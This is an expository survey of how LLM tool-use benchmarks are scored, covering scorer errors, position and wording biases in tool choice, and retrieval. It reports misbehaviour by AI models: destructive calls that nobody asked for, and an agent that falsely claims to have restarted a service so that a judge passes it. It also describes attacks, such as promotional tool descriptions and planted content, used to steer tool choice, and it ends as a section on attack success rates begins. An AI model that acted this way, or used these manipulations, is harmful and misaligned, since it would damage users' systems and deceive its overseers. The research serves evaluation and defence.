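A model that never calls a tool would pass every irrelevance test, so results on these tests need to be read alongside results on tests that require a call. Kovalenko and Redchych report that Phi-4-mini, with its standard parser, produced no readable calls in BFCL's multi-turn tasks. The same setup could score perfectly on irrelevance even if the model could not distinguish relevant tools from irrelevant ones.

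The same trade-off appears in filters that block calls before they run. Malagnino and colleagues' filter, T-Lens, reads the model's internal signals about its uncertainty and whether the tools fit the request. When they allowed each filter to block 5% of the necessary calls in BFCL, T-Lens stopped 52% of the inappropriate ones, while a simpler filter that used only the model's uncertainty about its output stopped 35%. On MetaTool, T-Lens stopped only 17%. The share of inappropriate calls a filter stops is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the share of necessary calls it blocks and the benchmark used.

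A wrong call can also do damage. Kovalenko and Redchych counted 129 destructive calls by xLAM-2-3B that were not in the reference answers for BFCL's 200 multi-turn conversations with a missing function. Models often called a destructive function in place of the missing one.

Asking the user first is often the safer choice, but BFCL's scripted user never replies to questions. An agent fails the turn if it stops to ask when the reference answer contains a call. When Kovalenko and Redchych added a simple user who answers, Claude Haiku 5.5's score rose from 49.1% to 53.5%, with most of the gain coming from clarifying questions. Even with this user available, Haiku had received a "yes" before only 3.8% of its destructive calls.

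### Scoring whole sequences in TRAJECT-Bench

*TRAJECT-Bench* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) scores the sequence of tool calls as well as the final answer. The benchmark has 1,228 tools from RapidAPI in ten domains, such as travel and finance, and 5,670 queries, most of which need between three and ten tools. In *parallel* tasks, the calls are independent, as when a traveler needs a flight search and a hotel search. In *sequential* tasks, one call supplies an input for the next. Each parallel task has a simple query that states the requirements directly and a hard one that only implies them, for example by asking for "hotels with good record" instead of hotels sorted by review score.

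The benchmark reports five main measures:

- *Exact match* is the share of queries for which the agent's tool names are exactly those in the reference, in the right order if the task is sequential.
- *Inclusion* is the average share of the reference tools that the agent called.
- *Usage* checks the parameters against the reference.
- *Trajectory satisfaction* is a score from an LLM judge, by default Claude 4, for how well the calls could solve the query.
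- *Accuracy* is the share of final answers that an LLM judge considers equivalent to the reference answer.

He and colleagues tested ten models from 2025 and gave each one all the tools from the query's domain. The table shows the results for five of these models, in percent.

| Model | Exact match, simple | Exact match, hard | Inclusion, hard | Accuracy, hard | Exact match, sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
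| Claude 4 | 84.6 | 44.5 | 66.8 | 51.7 | 81.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.1 | 44.2 | 65.2 | 49.8 | 80.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 83.3 | 43.9 | 66.9 | 45.8 | 82.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 81.5 | 32.1 | 66.6 | 44.8 | 82.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 81.7 | 15.5 | 58.9 | 38.0 | 69.3 |

The wording of the query affected scores much more than the dependence between steps did. Claude 4's exact-match score fell by 40 percentage points from simple to hard queries, but only by about 3 points from simple parallel tasks to sequential ones. GPT-5 mini scored almost as high as the leading models on simple queries but far lower on hard ones, so a benchmark with only direct requests would have missed most of the difference.

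Exact match can also be too strict. GPT-5 mini gave the right final answer on 38.0% of hard queries but matched the reference tools on only 15.5%. If the judge graded the answers correctly, at least 22.5% of the queries ended in a correct answer without the exact set of reference tools. The model may have used different tools that also worked, made an unnecessary call, or answered without needing one of the reference tools.

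The judge's trajectory scores gave little credit for unexpected routes. They closely followed exact match, with 8.5 for Claude 4 on simple queries and 4.9 on hard ones, and He and colleagues conclude that the judge can stand in for exact match when no reference is available. But GPT-5 mini received only 1.7 on hard queries, so the judge may have penalized such routes nearly as heavily as exact match did.

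The results also allow a rough test of whether an agent finds each tool independently. Claude 4 included 66.8% of the necessary tools on hard queries. If it had found each tool independently at that rate, it would have found all of them in at most 0.668³, or 30%, of tasks with three or more tools. Its exact-match rate was 44.5%, so its mistakes must have been concentrated in some of the queries. Performance fell most steeply between three and five tools, which is consistent with a constant error rate per tool because that also produces its largest drops early on. But a constant error rate does not explain why o4-mini and Kimi K2 declined sharply after seven tools.

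He and colleagues also tried tool retrieval, which gave the model a list of 20 tools for each query. On hard queries, a retriever designed for tools found only 57.8% of the necessary tools in the query's domain, and Claude 4's exact match fell to 2.8%. Exact match alone would not have shown that many of the tools the model was supposed to choose were missing from its list. When the model worked in a loop and the retriever searched again before each step, exact match recovered to 47.2%.

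### Turning category scores into one number

BFCL V4's overall score is a weighted average of its categories, and the weights can decide which model comes first. "Non-live" is BFCL's name for the original single-turn calls, and "hallucination" means the two irrelevance tests. An improvement of one point on agentic tasks raises the overall score as much as four points on live single-turn calls. Two invented models show the effect:

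| Category | Weight | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic | 40% | 50 | 65 |
| Multi-turn | 30% | 60 | 50 |
| Live | 10% | 80 | 75 |
| Non-live | 10% | 90 | 85 |
| Hallucination | 10% | 85 | 80 |
| **Overall, official weights** | | **63.5** | **65.0** |
| **Overall, equal weights** | | **73** | **71** |

Model A scores higher in four of the five categories, but model B ranks first under the official weights because it leads by 15 points on agentic tasks. Both rankings are reasonable, since someone who needs an agent for web research may prefer B, while a company whose agent mainly talks with customers would probably do better with A.

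Test sets within a category can also carry different weights. EvalScope's published sample results are consistent with averaging the two web-search sets and the three memory sets separately, then weighting the two averages equally. On that weighting, each web-search set makes up 10% of the overall score, as much as all the non-live calls together, and each memory set makes up just under 7%.

A model can lose at most ten points in the hallucination category, even if it calls an irrelevant tool every time. It would also lose points on multi-turn tasks with missing functions or information, but strong results elsewhere could make up for much of the loss. The hallucination score is therefore worth checking separately before giving an agent access to a tool like `terminate_instance`.

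## How do the number, wording and order of tools change the choice?

A model can choose different tools for the same request depending on the number of tools listed, the wording of each schema and the order of the tools. Researchers measure these effects by changing the list while keeping the model and the request the same.

### Longer lists

Agents usually make more mistakes when they have more tools to choose from. *Scaling Enterprise Agent Routing* (2026) cites a stress test with 49 to 741 tools in which performance fell by 7% to 85%. In experiments for *JTPRO* (2026), increasing the number of tools from 500 to 1,000 mainly reduced how often the model picked the right tool. When it did, it still filled in the arguments well.

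Models can also become more likely to call no tool. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026) reports that the share of cases without a call rose from 8% to 19% as schemas took up more of the context, the text a model can read at once. A model with a long list might therefore do better on an irrelevance test simply because it calls fewer tools.

A tool list can grow too long for the model's context. In *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026), an agent completed nine of ten tasks when given 42 or 200 tools but none when given 2,000, because the schemas did not fit. Tool retrieval avoids this problem, but the retriever tested there found only 65% of the necessary tools in a library of 200 and 44% in one of 2,000.

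### Finding the right tool and choosing it

When an agent uses retrieval to make a short list of tools, researchers can score the search and the model's choice separately. The *hit rate* is the share of requests for which the list includes the right tool. *Choice accuracy* is the share of those hits for which the model then picks the right tool. Multiplying the two gives the share of all requests that end with the right tool.

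*How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) measured both. The study pooled 370 functions from BFCL into one library, where similar functions such as `calc_area_triangle` and `calculate_triangle_area` can match the same request. A keyword search ranked the functions for each of 120 requests, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to pick exactly one from a list of the top-ranked functions. Some lists had a fixed length. For the adaptive lists, a small trained program used the search scores to set the length.

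| List | Average length | Hit rate | Choice accuracy | Right tool overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 2.2 | 76.9% | 93.1% | 71.7% |
| Always five tools | 5 | 84.2% | 87.1% | 73.3% |
| Always one tool | 1 | 65.0% | 100% | 65.0% |

Claude chose more accurately from the adaptive lists (93.1% against 87.1%), but the five-tool lists led to the right tool more often overall, by 1.6 percentage points. That difference is about two requests, which is too small to show which method is better.

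The comparison of choice accuracy is also biased towards short lists. With a single tool, Claude scored 100% because it had no alternative. The adaptive lists left out the right tool more often, probably on harder requests, and the 93.1% excludes those requests.

A fairer comparison uses the 78 requests for which the search ranked the right tool first, so that every list included it. Claude picked it 96.2% of the time from the adaptive lists and 94.9% from the five-tool lists, a difference of one request. For another 23 requests, the right tool ranked second to fifth. The five-tool lists always included it, and Claude picked it 60.9% of the time. The adaptive lists included it in 62.3% of cases, and Claude picked it in 76.8% of those, or 48% of all cases for these 23 requests.

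### Correcting the hit rate for chance

A hit rate is hard to interpret without the size of the library. If a retriever shows 10 of 20 tools, it will include the right one half the time even if it picks them at random. Repantis, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The 99% Success Paradox*, introduced a measure called *Bits-over-Random* (BoR) to correct for this:

BoR = log₂(P_obs / P_rand)

P_obs is the observed hit rate, and P_rand is the hit rate of a random list of the same length. Each bit stands for a doubling over chance, so 0 bits means no better than random and 3 bits means eight times better. If the library has *N* tools, of which *R* would be right, and the list shows *K*, then

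P_rand = 1 − C(N − R, K) / C(N, K)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. The fraction is the chance that a random list misses every right tool. With only one right tool, P_rand is simply *K*/*N*.

Suppose a retriever shows five tools, and the one right tool is among them 90% of the time. In a library of 20 tools, five chosen at random would include the right one 25% of the time, so the retriever does 3.6 times better than chance (1.8 bits). In a library of 3,251 tools, five chosen at random would include it about 0.15% of the time, so the same 90% hit rate is about 585 times better than chance (9.2 bits).

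A random list is even more likely to include a suitable tool when several tools are suitable. If 3 of 20 tools are right and the list shows 10, a random list includes at least one of them 89% of the time. A retriever with a 90% hit rate would then be barely better than chance.

Once the hit rate stops improving, doubling the length of the list lowers the measure by about one bit. Because a hit in a short list scores higher than a hit in a long one, Repantis and colleagues used the measure to train the program that set the adaptive lists. But the list length that scores highest is not always the best one for the agent. In the test with Claude, the five-tool lists led to the right tool more often than the single-tool lists, even though their hit rate was only about 62 times better than chance, compared with about 240 times for the single-tool lists.

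How far a retriever beats chance also depends on whether chance is calculated from the full library or only from the tools the retriever searches. For tests on ToolBench, whose single-tool requests draw on 3,251 tools, Repantis and colleagues gave the retriever 50 candidates per request. When five of these were shown, they included the right tool 64.7% of the time, which is 6.5 times the chance rate of 10%. Using the chance rate for the full library would raise that to about 420 times, although the retriever searched only 50 tools for each request.

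### Short lists against the full library

Most retrievers compare the request with the tools' descriptions. *TRACER* (Kher, DK and colleagues, 2026) instead uses records of past successful runs. At each step, its retriever looks up which tools came next after the same sequence of calls. It ranks them by how often they came next and how closely the current conversation resembles the earlier ones. The model then chooses from the top-ranked tools.

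The main test used 128 tools for retail and telecom customer service, some from τ²-bench and some synthetic. GPT-5.4 chose the right tool in 57.2% of steps when it saw the full library and in 61.9% when it saw five tools selected by TRACER. The TRACER list also cut the input by 80%. With five tools from an ordinary search of the descriptions, accuracy was only 27.7%, so a short list helps only if the retriever is good. TRACER's lists also include information from past runs that the model did not have when it saw the full library, so the gain does not come from length alone.

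Some of the gain came from removing a general tool that the model often called by mistake. On steps that required one of five specialized tools, such as one for adding a gift message, GPT-5.4 called `get_order_details` 36.4% of the time with the full library and 16.4% of the time with TRACER.

Across six test environments and four models, short lists of tools scored higher than the full library in 21 of 24 combinations. This count includes a version of TRACER that adds three widely used tools to every list. The full library scored 0.3 points higher with Grok-4 in the main test, and about 2 points higher with both GPT-5.4 and Grok-4 in a banking environment. Banking agents rely on general tools, such as a search of the bank's documents, that can be useful at any point, so past sequences of calls do little to predict when an agent will need them.

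In all these tests, the researchers replaced the agent's call with the reference call after each step, so one mistake could not lead to another. When GPT-5.4 continued from its own choices instead, it did worse with short lists than with the full library in 8 of 12 combinations of library size and list length. At best, short lists roughly matched the full library, with 58.3% task success for a list of 30 tools against 58.2% for all 128. The agent more often reached a sequence of calls that the past runs did not contain, and the retriever then fell back on searching descriptions. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini still gained up to 15 points from short lists.

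### Tools that do the same job

A retriever may return several tools that would all work, and such duplicates are common among MCP tools. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (Li, Qiao and Gao, 2026) examined the metadata of 367,174 tools and found 169 distinct records named `send_email`, with 78 different sets of parameters.

To find out which differences affect the choice, they ran controlled comparisons with five models: GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus. The five tasks were sending an email, getting the weather, placing an order, and creating an issue or a pull request on the software platform GitHub. For each task, the models received 50 requests and a list of two, three or five tools that could all do the task.

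Li and colleagues compared tools that differed in exactly one field within each list: the server name, tool name, description or parameters. For names and parameters, they compared a common form with a less common one. For descriptions, they compared a brief text with one that also explained the parameters. They rotated the lists so that each tool appeared equally often in each position.

They analyzed the choices with a *conditional logit* model, which gives each tool a score and turns the scores into probabilities:

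Pr(Y = i) = exp(βxᵢ + γᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βxⱼ + γⱼ)

*Y* is the position of the chosen tool, and xᵢ is 1 if the tool in position *i* has the common form (or the fuller description) and 0 otherwise. β measures how strongly the model prefers that form, and γᵢ measures the advantage of position *i* over the last position. A tool's chance of selection is its exponentiated score divided by the sum of the exponentiated scores of all the tools. Because the tools changed places, the analysis can separate the effect of wording from the effect of position.

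Suppose there are two tools, and the first position has an advantage of γ = 2. If the second tool has the preferred parameters, with β = 3.82 (the median size of the clear parameter effects), its chance of selection is e^3.82 / (e^3.82 + e^2), or 86%. If it has only a preferred server name, with the median effect of 1.48, its chance is 37%.

The table shows the results for lists of three tools. An effect counts as clear if its 95% confidence interval excludes zero. Some effects have no estimate because a model's choices were too uniform for the analysis to produce a finite number.

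| Field | Clear effects | Direction of the clear effects |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 23 of 28 | 22 favor the common form |
| Description | 21 of 30 | All favor the fuller description |
| Server name | 19 of 29 | 17 favor the common form |
| Tool name | 6 of 29 | All favor the common form |

Parameters had the largest effects, although they are officially meant to specify how to call a tool the model has already chosen. Models generally preferred separate fields to a single object containing the same information. When the task was to create an issue, they chose tools with separate fields in at least 93% of trials.

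The format of the request also affected which tool the models chose. Models preferred a tool with separate `owner` and `repo` fields to one with a single `repository` field. This preference weakened in all five models when the request gave the owner and repository as one path, such as "cedar-labs/web-dashboard", and Qwen switched to preferring the single field.

In the most striking result, Li and colleagues renamed the `to` parameter of an email tool. Models chose the renamed tool over the original in only 1% to 10% of trials when the parameter was called `recipient_id`, compared with 35% to 51% when it was called `receiver`. This is probably because `recipient_id` suggests an internal number rather than an email address. When both tools had the same explanation of the field, the original's share against the `recipient_id` version fell from at least 90% to between 50% and 60%. Models may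 therefore have made a reasonable guess from an ambiguous schema when they avoided `recipient_id`.

### The same tools in a different order

When two tools are nearly identical, their position can largely determine which one a model picks. In a study by Li and colleagues, all five models chose the first of two order-placing tools in 92% to 100% of trials when the tools differed only in a name.

Tool order also affected earlier models' choices. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (2025), later published as *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 two tools with the same function and description. The model correctly called the tool listed first in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. *BiasBusters* (2025) found that most models strongly favored either particular tools or particular positions, while a few did both. Rewording the system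 prompt changed which tools they favored but did not remove the bias.

The same model can prefer different tool positions in different experiments. Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the first of two neutrally described tools in only 21% of trials. In several of the two-tool comparisons by Li and colleagues, the same model always picked the first. The two studies used different requests and tool lists. A researcher therefore can't measure a model's position bias once and subtract it from later scores.

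### What a fixed list measures

A benchmark that uses one wording and one order for its tools measures a model's preferences together with its competence. Suppose two tools work equally well, but the answer key accepts only one. A model that picks the first tool 95% of the time scores 95% if the accepted tool always comes first and 5% if it always comes second, whether or not it understands the tools.

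Faghih and colleagues observed an effect of this size from wording. To simple BFCL cases, they added a copy of the correct tool with a longer description that included promotional claims and a usage example. They ran each case with the two tools in both orders. GPT-4.1 correctly used the edited tool in 75.6% of cases and the original in 6.2%, a ratio of about 12 to 1. For Qwen2.5-7B, the ratio was 11 to 1. A tool provider or an attacker could exploit this to attract more calls.

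After the edits, GPT-4.1 still made a correct call to at least one of the two tools in 80.6% of cases, compared with 81.0% when both copies had the same description. The same answers would therefore score about 81% if either tool counted as correct, but about 6% if only the original did.

Counting every equivalent tool as correct solves part of the problem. To deal with order, researchers can run each case several times, rotating the list of tools by one place each time. With five tools, five runs put every tool in every position, whereas testing all possible orders would take 120. The average score then no longer depends on where the right tool was first listed. But a deployed agent usually sees the tools in one order, so its operator also needs to know how much the score varies between positions.

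Wording is harder to balance because a description can vary in many ways. Its effect also depends on how competing tools are described. In the email task, Li and colleagues found that a fuller description helped a tool when most of its competitors had brief ones, but not when most had full ones. For Gemini, the effect went from clearly positive to clearly negative. A test of one rewritten description may therefore not predict what happens once other providers improve theirs.

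### When only one tool will do

Some evidence supports the view that these preferences matter less when only one tool is adequate, because a competent model will then choose it whatever the wording and order. Li and colleagues offered models two email tools, only one of which had a field for copying in another person (CC). When the request did not mention a copy, models mostly picked whichever tool came first. When it asked for one, all five models picked the tool with the CC field in every valid trial, even when it came second.

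Wang also found that clear requirements can override both praise and order. In tests of two small models, GPT-5.4 nano and mini, when both tools were suitable, adding four kinds of praise to a tool's description raised its share of choices by about 43 percentage points. But neither model ever chose a tool that did not cover the required region or language, with or without praise.

Some models often choose an inadequate tool when they have to work out which one is adequate. Li and colleagues repeated the CC test after renaming the `to` parameter `recipient_id` in the only tool that could send a copy. Gemini and Qwen still always chose that tool, but GPT, Claude and DeepSeek chose it in only 53% to 67% of trials. In the remaining trials, they chose a tool that could not fulfil the request.

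GPT-5.4 nano also chose tools whose numeric limits were too small for the task, in 16% of trials without praise and 51% with it. For a 300 MB file, it chose a tool with a 5 MB limit over one with a 2 GB limit in half the trials without praise and in 80% with it. Wang separated numeric limits from the other limits only after seeing the data, so the size of this difference is less certain than the main result.

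In *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) tested more kinds of unsuitable tool by placing flawed look-alikes next to the right tool. Some required an input that the agent did not have, such as an access key. Six commercial models called these in an average of 0.8% of tasks, but two small open models did so in 24.5% and 29.2%. The commercial models more often called tools whose descriptions made exaggerated claims, doing so in 21.6% of tasks. GPT-4.1, for instance, used a converter described as research-grade to turn five miles into kilometers.

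Wording also affects scores on benchmarks with a single right answer. In Wang's tests with numeric limits, GPT-5.4 nano chose the capable tool in 49% of trials when the weaker tool's description contained praise, and in 84% when it did not. The figure was 88% when the listings left out the praise and gave the limits as separate fields. Depending on how it worded the listings, a benchmark could report any of these figures as nano's accuracy at choosing a capable tool.

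## How often do the automatic scorers get it wrong?

To find out how often an automatic scorer wrongly passes or fails a run, people have to read the runs and compare their verdicts with the scorer's. In July 2026, Vaghasiya and colleagues published such an audit of four benchmarks. Three experts reviewed 496 runs, including the tool calls, their results and the changes to the system. They disagreed with the official verdict on 92 runs (18.5%).

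| Benchmark | Scorer | Model tested | Runs reviewed | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench Retail | Database comparison and message checks | Kimi-K2.6 | 112 | 11 (9.8%) |
| MCP-Atlas | LLM judge | MiniMax-M2.7 | 89 | 12 (13.5%) |
| BFCL V4 | Call structure and simulated state | MiniMax-M2.7 | 200 | 40 (20.0%) |
| LiveMCPBench | LLM judge | MiniMax-M2.7 | 95 | 29 (30.5%) |

Vaghasiya and colleagues give the direction of the errors only for τ²-bench, where the scorer wrongly failed eight runs and wrongly passed three. Because these errors partly cancel out, the agent's score was only about 4.5 percentage points too low, even though almost 10% of the verdicts were wrong.

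### What the 18.5% covers

The figure is not an estimate for tool-use benchmarks in general. The audit covered all 95 tasks in LiveMCPBench, but only 89 of the 1,000 in MCP-Atlas and 200 of the thousands in BFCL. Vaghasiya and colleagues do not explain how they chose these subsets. They write in their method section that experts inspected each "flagged" instance, but in describing the experiment they write that experts reviewed every task. If someone selected suspicious runs first, the reported error rates are too high.

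They also tested only one model per benchmark. An agent that often approaches tasks in unusual ways gives a strict scorer more chances to make mistakes, so the scorer's error rate could be different with another model.

The experts probably made some mistakes too. The review took 89 hours, or about 11 minutes per run. If all three experts read every run, each spent less than four minutes on it on average. The paper's main example of a "Retail" task wrongly marked as failed is about flight reservations, so at least one case seems to come from a different part of τ²-bench.

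The paper also introduces a rival benchmark, Tool-Veritas, which gave its creators a reason to look for faults in the existing ones. They report that Tool-Veritas's scorer agreed with experts on 95.5% of 420 runs. These runs involved different tasks and mostly different models from those used to check the existing benchmarks' scorers, so the comparison does not show that the new scorer is better.

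### Wrong answer keys

Other researchers have found similar faults, which makes the audit's general finding more credible. Many of them are in the reference answers.

In the flight example, a traveler asked the agent to cancel two reservations and give the total cost of any other upcoming flights. Two reservations remained, at $402 and $306, and the agent answered $708. It made all five expected calls and left the database in the correct state. The scorer still failed it because the final message did not contain the text "1628", a total that included reservations the traveler was canceling.

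*SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found reference answers in the original τ-bench that break the benchmark's own policies. In a retail task, the reference answer exchanges a product for the identical product, although the policy requires a different option. In an airline task, it issues a $150 certificate for a delayed flight. The policy allows this only after the customer changes or cancels the reservation, and this customer wanted to do neither. An agent that followed the policy would fail both tasks.

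Princeton HAL lists known problems in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks on its *Benchmark* page and offers the other 26 as a clean version. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard recorded GPT-5's 30% score on all 50 original tasks. The verdicts on the 24 faulty tasks were not necessarily all wrong, since an agent can also fail such a task through its own mistakes. Many of Sierra's later repairs came from outside audits, especially one by Amazon.

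*Switchcraft* (Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues, 2026) corrected 71 of the 506 reference answers in CONFETTI (14%) while building a program that chooses the cheapest suitable model for each tool call. In one case, a user asked for a savings account balance, but the reference contained the checking account number. The paper also clarified 86 requests, nearly all because the reference assumed a year that the user had not mentioned. GPT-5 flagged suspected errors and a person decided what to change. Nobody checked the entries that GPT-5 had not flagged, so some errors may remain.

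### Checks that are too strict or too loose

A scorer can also apply a correct answer key too strictly. In 50 multi-turn BFCL tasks that Vaghasiya and colleagues examined more closely, the scorer marked 25 runs as failures, 20 of them because the final state did not match the reference. In some of these 20, the agent had left out a necessary action. In others, the states differed only in punctuation or in a field irrelevant to the task, or the run ended before the agent could correct a mistake. The paper does not report how many runs fell into each group.

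BFCL's check of single calls has similar problems. Agarwal and colleagues found that it rejects "15 June" if the reference answer has "15th June", and rejects search keywords in a different order. They wrote a more lenient checker and ran both checkers on GPT-5.3's answers to 2,351 single-turn BFCL cases. The two disagreed on 73 cases, or 3%, so the rate of wrong verdicts may be much lower in this part of BFCL than the 20% found in the audit. But both checkers use the same reference answers, so comparing them cannot reveal errors in those answers. BFCL's checker was not designed for CONFETTI, where it passed none of GPT-5.3's answers, while the lenient one passed 53%.

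Some scorers are supposed to check only the outcome but fail agents that reach it by a different route. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) describes a banking extension of τ-bench in which an agent could fail for looking up a list of accounts once more than the reference did. The extra lookup didn't change the accounts, but the software logged it in the database that the scorer compared with the reference. A later version fixed this.

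Checks for particular text can also accept wrong answers. In a task from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of office work, the agent has to tell three managers what their equipment requests cost and whether the budget is sufficient. The scorer only checks for the totals. Xiao and Cai wrote test replies that gave the right totals but reversed all three budget decisions, and the scorer gave them full marks. Because no agent wrote the replies, the test does not show how often this happens in practice.

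A scorer may pass an agent that did nothing useful. In one τ²-bench run, the user asked to return two orders, and the agent transferred the conversation to a human without making the returns. The agent passed because the reference database contained no returns either.

LLM judges can make the same mistake if they rely on the agent's final message, because an agent that falsely reports restarting web-07 may write the same message as one that called `restart_service`. Vaghasiya and colleagues list this among the judges' errors but do not describe a specific case.

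### Criteria that change with each evaluation

LiveMCPBench's default scorer uses an LLM to list key points for each task, and an LLM judge then grades the run against that list. The scorer generates a new list for every evaluation, so the criteria for the same run may be stricter in one evaluation than in another. Human annotators wrote steps for each task, but the scorer uses these only if it cannot generate key points. The default judge, GPT-4.1 mini, is also weaker than the one LiveMCPBench recommends.

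Vaghasiya and colleagues ran the whole benchmark 23 times with the same setup. Scores ranged from 57.9% (55 of 95 tasks) to 76.8% (73 tasks), with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points. This standard deviation is close to the 4.7 points that chance alone would produce if every task independently had a 69% probability of passing.

Some of this variation came from the agent, which attempted every task again in each run. Measuring how much came from the judge would require grading the same saved runs repeatedly.

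### Judges follow the answers they see

A judge that sees a reference answer may repeat the mistakes in that answer. *Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges on individual arguments in tool calls. Five were open language models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, and the other two were models that return only a probability. Each judge saw part of the conversation, the tool's schema and one proposed value for the argument.

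For each judge and benchmark, Ma and colleagues set a threshold at which the judge accepted 80% of correct values. They then compared correct values that appeared in the visible conversation with correct values that did not. On two benchmarks with multi-step tasks, the judges accepted values absent from the conversation 23 to 36 percentage points less often, partly because they received only the first 1,000 characters of each tool result. On a third benchmark, where the judges received everything, they still accepted correct default values from the tool's schema 14 to 51 points less often than values from the conversation.

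In a further test with 257 requests, the correct value was in a list of eight that an earlier tool had returned. It was either second, where the judge could see it, or last, where the judge could not. A wrong value was visible in both versions. Four judges scored correct values above wrong ones in 92% to almost 100% of comparisons when the correct value was visible, but in only 40% to 49% when it was hidden, slightly worse than guessing. The judges tended to favor the wrong value they could see instead of becoming uncertain.

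Ma and colleagues also gave the judges a short text naming the expected value, then replaced that value with a wrong one. On two of the three benchmarks, acceptance of correct values fell by 15 to 57 points and acceptance of wrong ones rose by 20 to 58 points. On the third, where a program had created the wrong values, the judges were harder to mislead into accepting them. A judge given CONFETTI's wrong account number would therefore probably reject an agent that looked up the correct account. The strongest commercial models might be harder to mislead, but Ma and colleagues did not test them as judges.

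A carefully written reference can still help. Ma and colleagues had another model read the full history and write the expected value without seeing the agent's proposal. With this reference, all four judges were better at telling correct values from wrong ones on all three benchmarks.

### Rescoring the same answers

Researchers can isolate a scorer's effect by grading the same saved answers before and after correcting it. Xiao and Cai did this as part of an audit of nine benchmarks in which a model or agent applies written rules, such as tax law or company policy. They chose benchmarks they could inspect and looked for specific faults, so they do not estimate an overall error rate. Most of the nine test written decisions rather than tool calls, but their scorers use similar methods.

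The table shows scores before and after correction on three of these benchmarks. The first two columns count accepted answers, and the third shows average scores.

| Model | RuleArena Tax (300 cases) | LegalBench tax amounts (96 cases) | ConditionalQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 209 → 224 | 8 → 91 | 58.6% → 58.6% |
| GPT6 Luna | 241 → 261 | 9 → 87 | 52.3% → 47.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 195 → 220 | 8 → 88 | 58.0% → 47.2% |

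In RuleArena Tax, the program that calculated the reference answers did not follow an instruction to replace a negative subtotal with zero. Fixing this changed 27 reference answers and reduced Haiku's lead over Gemma from 14 cases to 4.

LegalBench's scorer deleted decimal points, so it read $259,487.13 as 25,948,713. It also could not accept zero as a correct answer. Correcting both faults moved Haiku from a tie for last place to first.

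ConditionalQA's scorer left out questions for which a model's answer was missing, for example because it was in the wrong format. Gemma had 53 missing answers out of 285, Luna had 24 and Haiku had none. Counting missing answers as zero turned a near-tie between Haiku and Gemma into an 11-point lead for Haiku.

### How scorer errors change a comparison

Scorer errors do more damage to a comparison if they affect one model more than another. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a standard formula that connects the observed score *p* to the true success rate *θ*:

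p = θs + (1 − θ)f

Here *s* is the share of successful runs that the scorer passes, and *f* is the share of failed runs that it passes. Suppose model A truly succeeds in 70% of tasks and model B in 60%. In both examples below, the scorer passes 5% of failed runs, and about 12% of its verdicts are wrong.

| | Model A | Model B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 70% | 60% | +10 points |
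| Scorer passes 85% of both models' successes | 61% | 53% | +8 points |
| Scorer passes 75% of A's successes and 95% of B's | 54% | 59% | −5 points |

If the error rates are the same for both models, the observed gap is the true gap multiplied by *s* − *f*, which is 0.80 here. The gap shrinks, but on average the better model still scores higher as long as *s* is larger than *f*. If the error rates differ, the worse model can score higher, for example if A often finds valid routes that are missing from the answer key while B usually follows the expected route.

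On Tool-Veritas, the automatic scorer slightly undercounted the tasks that some models completed. The experts judged that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax-M3 had each completed 66 of 70 tasks, but the scorer passed Sonnet on 66 and MiniMax on 62. It passed GPT-4o mini on 58 tasks, compared with 64 for the experts, so it widened the gap between Sonnet and GPT-4o mini from two tasks to eight.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that two LLM judges ranked two models in the wrong order on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but one judge's verdicts put it 12.7 points behind and the other's put it 11.5 points behind. Both judges were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for Qwen than for Gemma.

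Researchers can correct a score if they know the scorer's error rates:

θ = (p − f) / (s − f)

For model A in the second row of the table, this gives (0.61 − 0.05) / 0.80, or 70%, which is the true rate. People have to grade a sample of runs by hand to estimate *s* and *f*. Doing this once and using the same rates for every model can make the comparison worse. In the last row of the table, applying the average rates to both models would increase B's false lead from 5 points to about 6. In Fiedler's biology test, a shared correction moved Gemma from 12.7 points behind to 33.

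Separate rates for each model avoid this problem but require more grading, and may not be enough if the judge is poor. With separate rates, Fiedler's estimate for the same judge was close to zero, with a 95% confidence interval from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Another method, which relies more on the hand-graded answers when the judge is poor, correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at 14.9 points, about three times the true lead.

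## How is the success of an attack on tool choice measured?

To test an attack on tool choice, researchers give an agent legitimate tasks, plant something in its tool library, its memory or the data it reads, and count how often the agent does what the attacker wanted. The usual measure is the *attack success rate* (ASR):

ASR = (attacked test cases that end in the attacker's outcome) / (all attacked test cases)

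*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 40 benchmarks published between 2023 and March 2026 and found that 12 use attack success rate (ASR) or a direct variant as their main measure. Depending on the benchmark, a successful attack may mean a call to one particular tool, a theft that takes several steps, or any failure of the user's task. Researchers also disagree about which cases to include in the denominator.

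### Three denominators for one attack

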